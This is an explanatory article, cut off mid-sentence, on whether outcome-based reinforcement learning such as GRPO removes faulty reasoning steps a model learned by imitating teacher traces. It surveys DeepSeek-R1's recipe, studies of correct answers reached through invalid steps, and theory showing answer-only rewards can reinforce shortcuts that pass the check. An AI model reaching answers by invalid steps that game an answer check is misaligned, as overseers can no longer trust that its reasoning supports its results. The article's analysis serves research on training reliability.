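# Whether outcome-based reinforcement learning repairs faulty reasoning steps learned by imitation

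## What happens when a model first imitates reasoning and is then rewarded for answers?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate steps, called a trace, before its answer. Developers commonly train one in two stages. In the first, the model (the student) learns to reproduce step-by-step solutions written by another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). In the second, the student writes its own solutions to problems with known answers, and a program rewards the ones that reach the correct answer.

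Suppose a teacher simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes, an invalid method that happens to give the right answer. A model that imitates this solution learns to cross out shared digits. During reinforcement learning, a program checks the model's final answers. If the model crosses out the sixes in 16/64 again, it gets the full reward. If it crosses out the twos in 12/24, it also gets 1/4, but receives no reward because the correct answer is 1/2. Reinforcement learning might remove such a habit, leave it alone or strengthen it, and the way the two training stages work makes the outcome hard to predict.

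### Imitation, token by token

The technical name of the imitation stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Fine-tuning takes a question x and the teacher's trace, token by token (y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on), and adjusts the student's parameters to lower this sum:

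loss = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here π is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. If that probability is 0.1, the token adds about 2.3 to the loss; if it is 0.9, the token adds about 0.1. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), a theoretical paper on backtracking, uses a simpler form of the loss, in which each token depends only on the one before it. In that setting, imitating the traces of a model already trained with reinforcement learning gives the student similar guarantees of efficient search.

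No term in the sum depends on whether a step is correct, so the student lowers its loss by making either "cross out the sixes" or "divide both numbers by 16" more probable when that step is the target. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) warns more generally that errors in fine-tuning data can propagate into the model's behaviour.

### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

That paper describes the best-known version of the two-stage method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, the open-weight model it released in January 2025. DeepSeek had first built another model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it to imitate reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning traces were hard to read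 and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek used a longer training process for R1 largely to fix these problems.

R1's training began with a small round of imitation, the "cold start", with R1-Zero as the teacher. The developers sampled several traces for each of several thousand prompts and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. They then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the reasoning and the summary in a more natural style, and human annotators checked the output. R1 therefore imitated an edited version of the text that had led to the answer.

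The developers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on checked answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. A response to a mathematics question earned 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not, while solutions to programming problems had to pass test cases. The developers left out mathematical proofs, the one kind of mathematics question in which the steps are the answer, because their correctness is difficult to determine. The reward also included a term for the share of words in the target language, so it was not quite a pure outcome reward (one that depends only on whether the final answer passes a check). That term depends on the trace, but it does not measure whether the steps are correct.

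The third stage was imitation again, on a much larger scale. DeepSeek-AI sampled several responses per prompt from the newly trained model, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which the developers added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. They then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set. Because they did not reuse the weights from the first two stages, a faulty habit learned in those stages could reach the finished model only through the text of the selected samples.

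A final round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. It kept the rule-based checks for reasoning problems and, in the last 400 steps, added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Stage | Starting weights | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start imitation | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Previous stage | 74.0 | 63.5 |
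| Imitation of filtered samples | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Final reinforcement learning | Previous stage | 79.8 | 65.9 |

The percentages are the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. After the cold start, the model scored well below R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the small data set. The first round of reinforcement learning made up most of the difference. All of these scores measure answers, so a model that reached the right answer through an invalid step, such as crossing out digits, would score just as well.

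### Students that only imitate

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller "distilled" models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their names can be confusing, because they are existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples from the third stage. DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to the released versions, though it acknowledged that doing so could substantially improve them and left that work to other researchers. A faulty step in a distilled model's output is therefore evidence only about imitation, unless someone has since added reinforcement learning. Imitation alone still produced strong results. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6% of AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no imitation.

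DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student to test the part of its reward that favors keeping to one language. Without that term, the traces mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding it kept the language consistent, with comparable mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores. Reinforcement learning can evidently make the wording of a trace worse while the answers remain about as accurate.

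In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-Tuning in R1-Style Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a few hundred R1 traces, excluding those that were too long or had wrong answers, and then rewarded it for right answers. Imitation alone did little for accuracy. The model began writing phrases such as "Let me check", but its score on the MATH benchmark fell from 23.8% to 18.4%. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, its accuracy rose from below 5% to above 80% during the reward stage. On MATH, however, it learned slightly more slowly during that stage than the base model did without imitation. Imitated traces therefore affect later reinforcement learning, sometimes for the worse, even when every trace ends in a correct answer.

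Developers were still using the order in 2026. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) finds the same components, imitation of long traces and reinforcement learning on checked answers among them, across the reports on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5, Qwen3, Magistral, Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the recipes of R1 and Qwen3 as one skeleton, with imitation to establish form and reinforcement afterwards, sometimes repeated in a loop. Newer models fit the description too:

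- *Ministral 3* (2026) reports fine-tuning on reasoning traces, then reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, then a stage based on preferences between responses. The light filter on its traces removed poor formatting, repetition and unwanted language switching.
- *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on successful traces, including some from preliminary reinforcement learning runs, before the main reinforcement stage.

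*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calls imitation followed by reinforcement "a common recipe" and lists distillation without reinforcement as a separate way to build a student model. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) uses only students distilled without reinforcement and argues that imitation alone gives competitive results in smaller models.

Although this two-stage training is widely used, researchers still disagree about what each stage contributes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes some studies in which reinforcement learning only concentrates a model's output on solutions it could already produce, and others in which new solutions appear. If the first group is right, a model that has learned a faulty step by imitation and never writes the valid one has little chance of learning it from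 rewards.

### From a checked answer to an update

Reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the answer goes by the name RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The algorithm behind R1, and behind many of the experiments on faulty traces, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to one question, scores each, and gives each an advantage:

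advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of eight responses are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each right response has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ −0.77. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight to compute the variance gives +1.21 and −0.72.) Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest.

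A correct response's advantage depends on how difficult the question is. If only one response in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65, so training strongly reinforces rare successes. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the group's rewards don't change the model. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, give this as a reason developers start with imitation, because the model needs some real chance of answering correctly before it can learn from rewards.

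GRPO computes one advantage for the whole response, so faulty and valid steps in the same response get the same advantage. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the advantage multiplies every term in that sum. In the example above, each token of a right response gets +1.29, including the tokens that say to cross out the sixes. A wrong response may contain nine valid steps and a slip in the tenth, and each of its tokens gets −0.77, including those in the valid steps. The full formula also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy of it, but neither the limit nor the penalty depends on whether a step is valid.

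A right-or-wrong reward gives the model far less information than imitation does. Chen and colleagues point out that it carries at most one bit per response; when three answers in eight are right, it carries about 0.95 bits. The mathematics samples in R1's large imitation stage averaged about 6,100 tokens, and each token was a separate target. Imitation can teach a particular step directly, while the reward affects a step only through its association, over many responses, with right or wrong answers.

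### Kinds of fault

That association separates invalid steps into two kinds. The first kind, an answer-breaking fault, usually makes the final answer wrong. For example, a student adding 27 and 38 works out 7 + 8 = 15, writes down the 5, forgets to carry the 1, and gets 55 instead of 65. A student with this habit will get the wrong answer on nearly every sum that needs a carry.

An answer-preserving fault is a faulty step in a trace that still tends to reach the right answer. One example is crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Errors can also offset each other, as when a student splits 25 × 12 into 25 × 10 and 25 × 2, miscalculates these as 240 and 60, and adds them to get the correct 300. Whether a fault counts as answer-preserving depends on the set of questions. Crossing out shared digits gives the right answer on 16/64, 19/95 and 26/65 but the wrong one on 12/24, so it becomes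 an answer-breaking fault if the training set contains enough ordinary fractions.

A valid step can still be unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the model's answer. Suppose a student multiplies 48 by 25 and writes 48 × 20 = 960, then 48 × 5 = 240, then 1,200. Every line is correct. An experimenter then changes 240 to 340 in the text and lets the student continue from there. If it still writes 1,200, the written sum probably did not produce the answer. A single trial cannot prove this, since the student might have noticed the change and silently corrected it, but the same result over many trials would be strong evidence.

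### What "repair" can mean

Claims that reinforcement learning repairs bad reasoning run together three results that call for different measurements.

Answer recovery is the return of accuracy to the level the student would have reached after imitating correct traces, so measuring it requires a comparison model. Suppose a student that imitated sound solutions (every step correct, and together sufficient for the answer) scores 70%, and one that imitated corrupted solutions scores 40%. If reinforcement learning raises the second student's score to 70%, its answers have recovered, and a score of 55% would mean they had recovered halfway. Without such a baseline, a rise in accuracy like R1's on AIME shows improvement but not whether the answers have recovered.

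In step repair, valid steps replace the faulty ones in the student's traces. For 16/64, the student stops crossing out the sixes and divides both numbers by 16. Confirming the repair requires checking the steps themselves, with a program where the task allows it and a human or model judge where it doesn't. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a student can score 100% while still crossing out digits if all the test questions resemble 16/64.

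The third result is an answer that depends on the steps. We can test for this by changing or deleting part of the trace, as with the altered 240, and seeing whether the answer changes. This dependence doesn't guarantee that the steps are valid either. A student that actually crosses out digits and takes its answer from what is left depends fully on a trace that is wrong.

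## How do faulty steps get into the student?

Faulty steps usually reach a student through its training data, because developers who collect teacher traces tend to check only the answers. According to Cetin and colleagues, developers usually keep the traces whose final answers match known solutions and often have another model tidy the wording and format, much as DeepSeek did for R1.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, as the teacher in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They chose difficult problems, checked its mathematics answers against reference answers, and ran its programs to see whether they worked. This left 12,000 mathematics and 5,000 coding problems with correct responses.

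Such a check works well against answer-breaking faults. Suppose a teacher writes 100 traces, of which 60 are sound, 30 contain a slip that ruins the answer, and 10 reach the right answer by an invalid method, such as crossing out digits. The check removes the 30 and keeps the other 70. The share of faulty traces falls from 40% to about 14%, but all ten answer-preserving faults remain, and their share rises from 10% to about 14%.

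The share of faulty traces among those that pass the answer check can be much higher on hard problems. If a teacher solves a problem soundly once in 100 attempts and reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning twice, two-thirds of the passing traces will be faulty. On an easy problem with 90 sound solutions and the same two faulty ones, the share is about 2%. Reformatting the traces afterwards makes faulty steps easier to read but doesn't correct them.

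### Right answers with faulty steps

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same dependence on difficulty in real solutions. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each of a set of solutions from twelve Qwen and LLaMA models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found an error in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level). The GSM8K figure is based on 200 solutions and the others on 500 each. No model did notably worse than the rest.

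Zheng and colleagues had three experts read each solution and, if they disagreed, added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed, so the rates describe only solutions that experts could agree on. The standard was strict, since missing justifications counted as errors along with wrong calculations. The solutions were short, averaging five to nine steps, unlike R1's long exploratory traces.

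*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar range with a model as the judge. Qwen3-32B flagged faulty reasoning in 20% to 40% of the right-answer solutions sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Those figures may be somewhat high, because when Ding and colleagues tested various judges against human labels, many caught most of the real faults but also flagged harmless details such as an unsimplified fraction.

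In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards, then sorted its solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning by type of fault. They combined automated analysis with review by four annotators.

| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | Dividing by x without ruling out zero, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
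| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring the rule true for every n | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Writing x = 1003 after a confused derivation that doesn't lead there | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Taking the largest triangle to be equilateral, which it happens to be | 18 |
| Error that can't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

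Some of these faults are more serious than others. Dividing by x without a check does no harm until the student meets a problem in which x can be zero, whereas crossing out digits fails on almost any fraction. Larger models made such errors too. On a set of 32 questions, GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them through faulty reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them through faulty reasoning. But Mang and colleagues had picked those questions because the small model's right answers to them all came from unsound reasoning, so these rates are probably higher than usual.

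In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten right-answer training traces from each of two teacher models, and judged four from the Gemma model and two from the Qwen model to be fundamentally flawed. In one problem, a student has to choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. The teacher counted the three programs that contain both mathematics courses, then counted the same three twice more under different descriptions, and added 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. It missed all six programs with only one mathematics course. The correct total is 3 + 6, which is also 9, so the trace passed the check on its final answer.

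### Dead ends and errors left standing

A wrong step in a long trace may not damage the argument. Reasoning models try ideas and abandon those that fail, and the remaining steps can still be valid.

Mang and colleagues show a solution that contains both harmless dead ends and real errors. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g satisfying a certain equation. The model first tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, which leads to 2 = 1, and then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, which leads to 4 = 2. It correctly rejects both pairs. Then it proposes f(n) = n with g(n) = 1 without deriving it, checks the case n = 1, and accepts the pair for every n. In a final "verification" it computes f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, which would rule out its own answer if it were true. The final answer is correct, but the model never corrects these errors.

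*ProcessBench* identifies the earliest error, which suits short solutions, but in an R1-style trace that error could be in an attempt the model later abandons. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a method better suited to long traces. Claude 4.5 labels each step and separately labels the reasoning up to that point, which in principle distinguishes corrected errors from uncorrected ones. Claude marked 13.7% of the steps in DeepSeek traces as faulty, 36.0% in Qwen traces and 38.8% in LLaMA traces, and human experts reviewed a sample of the labels. However, the data include many traces with wrong answers, which filtering for correct answers would have removed. None of these studies measured how often an R1-style trace with a right answer contains an uncorrected error.

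### Cleaning traces by consensus

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, warn that reasoning traces with correct answers but faulty steps can harm the models that imitate them. They propose cleaning up these traces with CRAFT, a method based on the assumption that when a model solves the same problem several times, valid steps recur and mistakes vary.

The model first writes five traces for a problem. CRAFT finds the terms that many of the steps share, scores each step by its overlap with those terms, and removes any step that scores more than one standard deviation below the average. A language model then turns each trace into a graph, with steps as nodes and logical links as arrows. CRAFT merges the five graphs and weights each arrow by the model's confidence in the link and the overlap in wording between the two steps. A trace without a given arrow adds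 nothing to its weight, so an arrow found in only one trace can weigh at most 1/5. Because CRAFT removes arrows that weigh less than 0.3, a link must occur in at least two traces to be kept. Finally, the model writes a new trace from the merged graph, one step at a time.

On OlympiadBench, this raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano from 44.1% to 63.2%, compared with 57.6% when the model took the most common answer from several attempts. Agreement between traces explains only a small part of the gain, since the method still reached 58.1% with one trace instead of five, when it had no other traces to compare. The rewritten traces also got better automatic quality scores, but these measure qualities like fluency and consistency with the problem, which a trace can have even if some of its inferences are invalid.

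Agreement between traces doesn't guarantee that a step is correct either. If all five traces cross out the sixes in 16/64, CRAFT will keep that step. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors can survive or even grow stronger. Their main experiments don't train a student on the cleaned traces, so it is still a conjecture that cleaning them helps imitation.

They also tried a simpler remedy, showing the model the correct answer and asking it to justify that answer. Across four models, this did not consistently improve the quality of the reasoning, and on GSM8K it slightly lowered the scores. A developer can't count on getting sounder traces by giving the teacher the answers in advance.

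### What the student takes from faulty traces

A student doesn't always learn the faults in its training data. Several researchers have trained students on false or altered traces without any reinforcement learning afterward, which shows what imitation does by itself.

Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on about 20,000 examples, mostly multiple-choice questions with explanations written by ChatGPT. Cho varied the share of examples in which the explanation defended a wrong answer. LLaMA 2's average benchmark score fell from 57.0% with no such examples to 55.8% when they made up 25% of the data, 54.1% at 50%, 51.1% at 75% and 45.7% at 100%.

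After fine-tuning on 100% false explanations, the model scored 19.7% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing would give 25%. It scored below chance on most subjects, which suggests that it could still tell which answers were right and had learned to avoid them. When Cho asked whom to visit when sick, the model picked an engineer over a doctor and praised engineers' problem-solving skills. Further fine-tuning on correct explanations restored most, but not all, of the lost performance. That second round was also imitation, so it doesn't show what outcome-based rewards would do. Every false explanation also came with a false answer, so a filter that checked only answers would have removed them all.

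Chandra and colleagues used errors that a teacher model had made naturally. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on different solutions to MATH problems. Its best test score during training was 23% with right-answer traces, 19% with wrong-answer traces, and only 17% with correct solutions written by people. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the student learns more easily from model-written text because it resembles the student's own, and that many steps in a wrong-answer trace are still valid.

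They then had the teacher write traces full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with traces that reached the right answer. The student scored 18% when a quarter of the data was flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters, and 8% when it imitated only flawed traces. Errors throughout a trace evidently do much more damage than the scattered mistakes in an ordinary wrong solution.

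Li and colleagues tested the content of the steps separately from their arrangement. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from QwQ with correct answers, on altered versions of those traces, and on an equal number of traces with wrong answers. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
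| Right answers, unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| 100% of digits randomized | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps. The result for deleted steps also suggests that removing every failed attempt from a trace would be a mistake, because students seem to learn from examples of backtracking.

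Random digits, though, are an unusually easy fault to ignore. When 70% of the digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left unchanged, plus a tenth of the rest), and each wrong digit only 7% of the time. A student that can work out the correct digit will therefore still learn to give it the highest probability. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the student can't learn the correct one from the data, which would explain the sudden collapse. But if a teacher consistently makes the same mistake, such as crossing out shared digits in every fraction, the invalid step is the most probable one in the data, and a good imitator will learn it.

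*RLKD* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that distilled students copy the surface form of a teacher's reasoning while still making errors on the key steps. This is plausible, but the paper supports it by citing earlier work, and its own main results measure answer accuracy. Its alternative is to reward the student for matching the teacher's steps in order, which also rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's mistakes.

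These experiments don't show how often a student repeats a teacher's specific error. A researcher could measure this by marking every place where the teacher divides by x without ruling out zero, then counting how often the student does the same on new problems. That count should be compared with counts for the student before imitation and for a copy trained on corrected traces. Cho, Li and colleagues, and Chandra and colleagues relied mainly on accuracy, which can miss faulty steps that don't change the final answer. Chandra and colleagues explain that checking every student trace by hand was impractical.

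## Which faulty steps can an outcome reward remove?

An outcome reward can remove a faulty step if traces that contain it reach the right answer less often than the student's other traces. Forgetting to carry the 1 makes a right answer less likely, so training on answers should remove that habit. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, so training should leave that habit in place if the same shortcut works on all the training questions. Since 2025, several groups of theorists have worked out when rewarding correct answers leads to valid steps, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they treat faulty steps that still give the right answer.

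### A theorem in favor of repair

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO favors sound traces on average, even though the reward depends only on the answer. They divide the responses to a question into sound and unsound ones. Let p be the share of sound traces, α the probability that a sound trace reaches the right answer, and β the same probability for an unsound trace. The average reward in a large group is then

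μ = pα + (1 − p)β

A sound trace earns α on average and an unsound one β. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, their expected advantages are

sound: (α − μ) ÷ σ = (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

unsound: (β − μ) ÷ σ = −p(α − β) ÷ σ

If α is greater than β, the expected advantage is positive for sound traces and negative for unsound ones. For example, suppose 40% of a student's traces are sound, and that sound traces succeed 80% of the time (α = 0.8) and unsound ones 30% (β = 0.3). The average reward and its standard deviation are then both 0.5, so sound traces have an expected advantage of +0.6 and unsound ones −0.4. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound traces rises throughout training.

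The proof makes two assumptions. The first, "logical coherence", is that α is greater than β. The second is that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values, and that it contains both right and wrong answers, since otherwise σ would be zero. Real groups are fairly small. R1's training used 16 responses per group, and at a success rate of 50%, the mean of a group that size typically differs from the true rate by about 12 percentage points.

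The theorem covers only the questions in the training set, and Wen and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee sound reasoning on new ones. A positive advantage for sound traces also doesn't always lower the probability of unsound ones, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of both. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured how much training on one trace would raise or lower the probability of another. Among a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's correct answers to MATH problems, traces that used the same method reinforced each other far more than traces that used different methods. Rewarding a sound trace could therefore raise the probability of a trace that follows the same method but skips a necessary check.

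Wen and colleagues acknowledge an exception to logical coherence. A base model may have incorrect biases from its original training that happen to give right answers, and rewards could then reinforce them. For such cases, they suggest human feedback or guidance from other models' solutions. They also see imitation as a remedy, explaining R1's cold start as a way to correct the base model's bad habits. They don't consider a student that learned its bad habits from the traces it imitated.

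### Three kinds of trace instead of two

The exception matters even when logical coherence holds, because α can exceed β on average while one kind of unsound trace reaches the right answer as often as sound traces do. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 30% of a student's traces are sound after imitation, and 90% of these reach the right answer. Another 50% contain an answer-breaking fault, and 10% of these reach the right answer. The remaining 20% contain an answer-preserving fault, and 90% of these reach the right answer.

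Suppose the developers keep only the traces with right answers, retrain the student to write each kind as often as it occurs among them, and repeat the process. (This is simpler than GRPO, but some real training methods work in a similar way.) Out of 1,000 traces, the developers keep 270 sound ones, 50 with the answer-breaking fault and 180 with the answer-preserving fault. That makes 500 in all, so the new shares are 54%, 10% and 36%. If the three success rates stay fixed, training continues like this:

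| Round | Sound (%) | Answer-breaking fault (%) | Answer-preserving fault (%) | Accuracy (%) | β (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 33 |
| 1 | 54 | 10 | 36 | 82 | 73 |
| 2 | 59 | 1 | 40 | 89 | 88 |
| Limit | 60 | 0 | 40 | 90 | 90 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to almost 90%. The share of sound traces doubles, but so does the share with the answer-preserving fault. Among right answers, the proportion with unsound reasoning falls only from 46% to 40%.

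All of this is consistent with the theorem. At the start, GRPO would give sound traces an expected advantage of +0.8 and unsound traces −0.34. The −0.34 averages −0.8 for the answer-breaking fault and +0.8 for the answer-preserving one, so GRPO would reinforce crossing out digits exactly as much as dividing properly.

Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, as bad reasoning leads to right answers less often. In this example it rises, because the unsound traces that survive are the ones that reach right answers. Once the fault that causes wrong answers is gone, β equals α and both expected advantages are zero, so the reward no longer pushes the student to change.

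The conclusion of *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) seems more hopeful. The paper studies graders that make mistakes, and defines J as the rate at which a grader passes good solutions minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. In its model, if J stays above zero, bad solutions eventually disappear, and the grader's mistakes only slow the process. The paper tests this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

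A program that checks answers is, in effect, an unreliable grader of reasoning. It passes sound traces at rate α and unsound ones at rate β, so J equals α − β. Answer-preserving faults pass far more often than other faults, although Rad and colleagues assume that the grader passes every kind of bad solution at the same rate. Because of this difference, J shrinks as training goes on. In the example, it falls from 0.57 to 0.17 and then 0.02, approaching zero while 40% of the traces are still faulty.

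### The success-rate rule

The same calculation works for any number of kinds of trace. If one kind has share pᵢ and success rate sᵢ, then after one round of filtering and retraining

new share = pᵢ × sᵢ ÷ μ

A fault therefore becomes more likely while its success rate is above the student's average, and less likely once its success rate falls below that average. The expected advantage in GRPO, (sᵢ − μ) ÷ σ, changes sign at the same point. Rad and colleagues compare this to natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness spread.

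A fault can spread before it declines because the average success rate rises during training. If the answer-preserving fault in the example succeeded 60% of the time instead of 90%, its share would rise from 20% to 27% in the first round, then fall to 23% and 16%, and eventually disappear. Someone who measured the student after only one round would conclude that rewards had made the fault more common.

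A faulty step is more dangerous when it leads to the right answer more often than the sound method does. Suppose a long but valid calculation gives the right answer 70% of the time, because the student sometimes makes mistakes, while an invalid shortcut gives the right answer 90% of the time. If 80% of the traces are sound at first, only about 24% will be sound after ten rounds of outcome-based training, even though accuracy rises from 74% to 85%.

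*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) proves a similar rule for individual steps. In the paper's model, the student chooses from a fixed set of operations at each step and trains only on traces with right answers. Training makes an operation more likely if a right answer is more likely when the student chooses it than when it doesn't, and less likely if the reverse is true.

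If the correct operation has such an advantage at every step, and the wrong ones have none, the student learns the correct sequence. The number of updates it needs grows with the square of the number of steps, which is manageable even for fairly long traces. It also depends on how much a wrong step lowers the chance of a right answer. If each wrong step multiplies that chance by r, their formulas imply a bound on training time proportional to 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. As r approaches 1, a wrong step stops affecting the answer and the guarantee disappears.

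Barzilai and colleagues also construct a case in which a student settles on a plainly worse method than one it has already tried. The question is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the student writes two digits. The checker accepts "1, 1" for both questions, but accepts "2, 2" only when the question is 1. Let p be the probability that the student writes a 1 at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p, by writing another 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because it must write another 2 and the question must be 1. Starting with 1 is therefore better only if p is greater than 1/3.

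Below that threshold, the student learns to write "2, 2" every time, and its accuracy stays at 50%. This happens even if p starts at 0.3, when the student writes the perfect response "1, 1" in 9% of its attempts. The result depends on the simplifying assumption that the student chooses its second digit without regard to the first. A language model can learn that a 1 should follow a 1, which makes it easier to escape the faulty response. Still, the result suggests that the same rewards could repair one student and not another, depending on how often each imitated the valid step.

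### Equal success, unequal growth

In the three-kind example, sound traces and traces with the answer-preserving fault keep their ratio of 3 to 2 throughout. That is exactly true for filtering and retraining, but not for GRPO. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a simplified learner that has one adjustable score for each possible outcome. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

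pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the outcome's reward minus the average. With equal rewards, the more common outcome still pulls ahead, because the learner samples it more often and so reinforces it more.

At the start of the example, a is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for both the sound traces and those with the answer-preserving fault. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the sound traces pull ahead. If the student had started with 20% sound traces and 30% with the fault, those with the fault would pull ahead at the same rate. The effect weakens as wrong answers disappear, because both values of a approach zero.

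Rad and colleagues find the same pattern in their model of GRPO, where the most common of several equally rewarded methods eventually displaces the others. Random variation adds to this, because each update uses a small sample of responses. In a simple grid world with four equally good regions, Sinha and colleagues found that GRPO put most of its probability on just one. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and trace length, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy. They define a strategy as a group of traces that respond alike to updates.

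These results hold whether or not the winning method is valid. If a teacher crosses out digits more often than it divides properly, and both methods give the right answers on the training questions, GRPO could make the student stop using the valid method altogether.

### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, so when every answer in a group is right, it can't favor dividing properly over crossing out digits. Such groups become common as accuracy improves. At a success rate of 90%, they make up about 43% of groups of eight.

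Progress slows well before that point. In Rad and colleagues' model with a perfect grader, the speed at which wrong answers disappear is proportional to [q(1 − q)]^1.5, where q is their share. Training is fastest when half the answers are wrong. It runs at about a fifth of that speed when 10% are wrong, and at less than 1% of it when 1% are wrong. A student will therefore have little pressure to drop a fault that ruins only one answer in a hundred. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, many right answers to easy questions still contained flawed reasoning when accuracy on those questions was close to 100%.

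In a mixed group, a faulty trace with a right answer also distorts the advantages of the other responses, as *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) points out. Suppose that one of the three right answers in a group of eight comes from a faulty trace:

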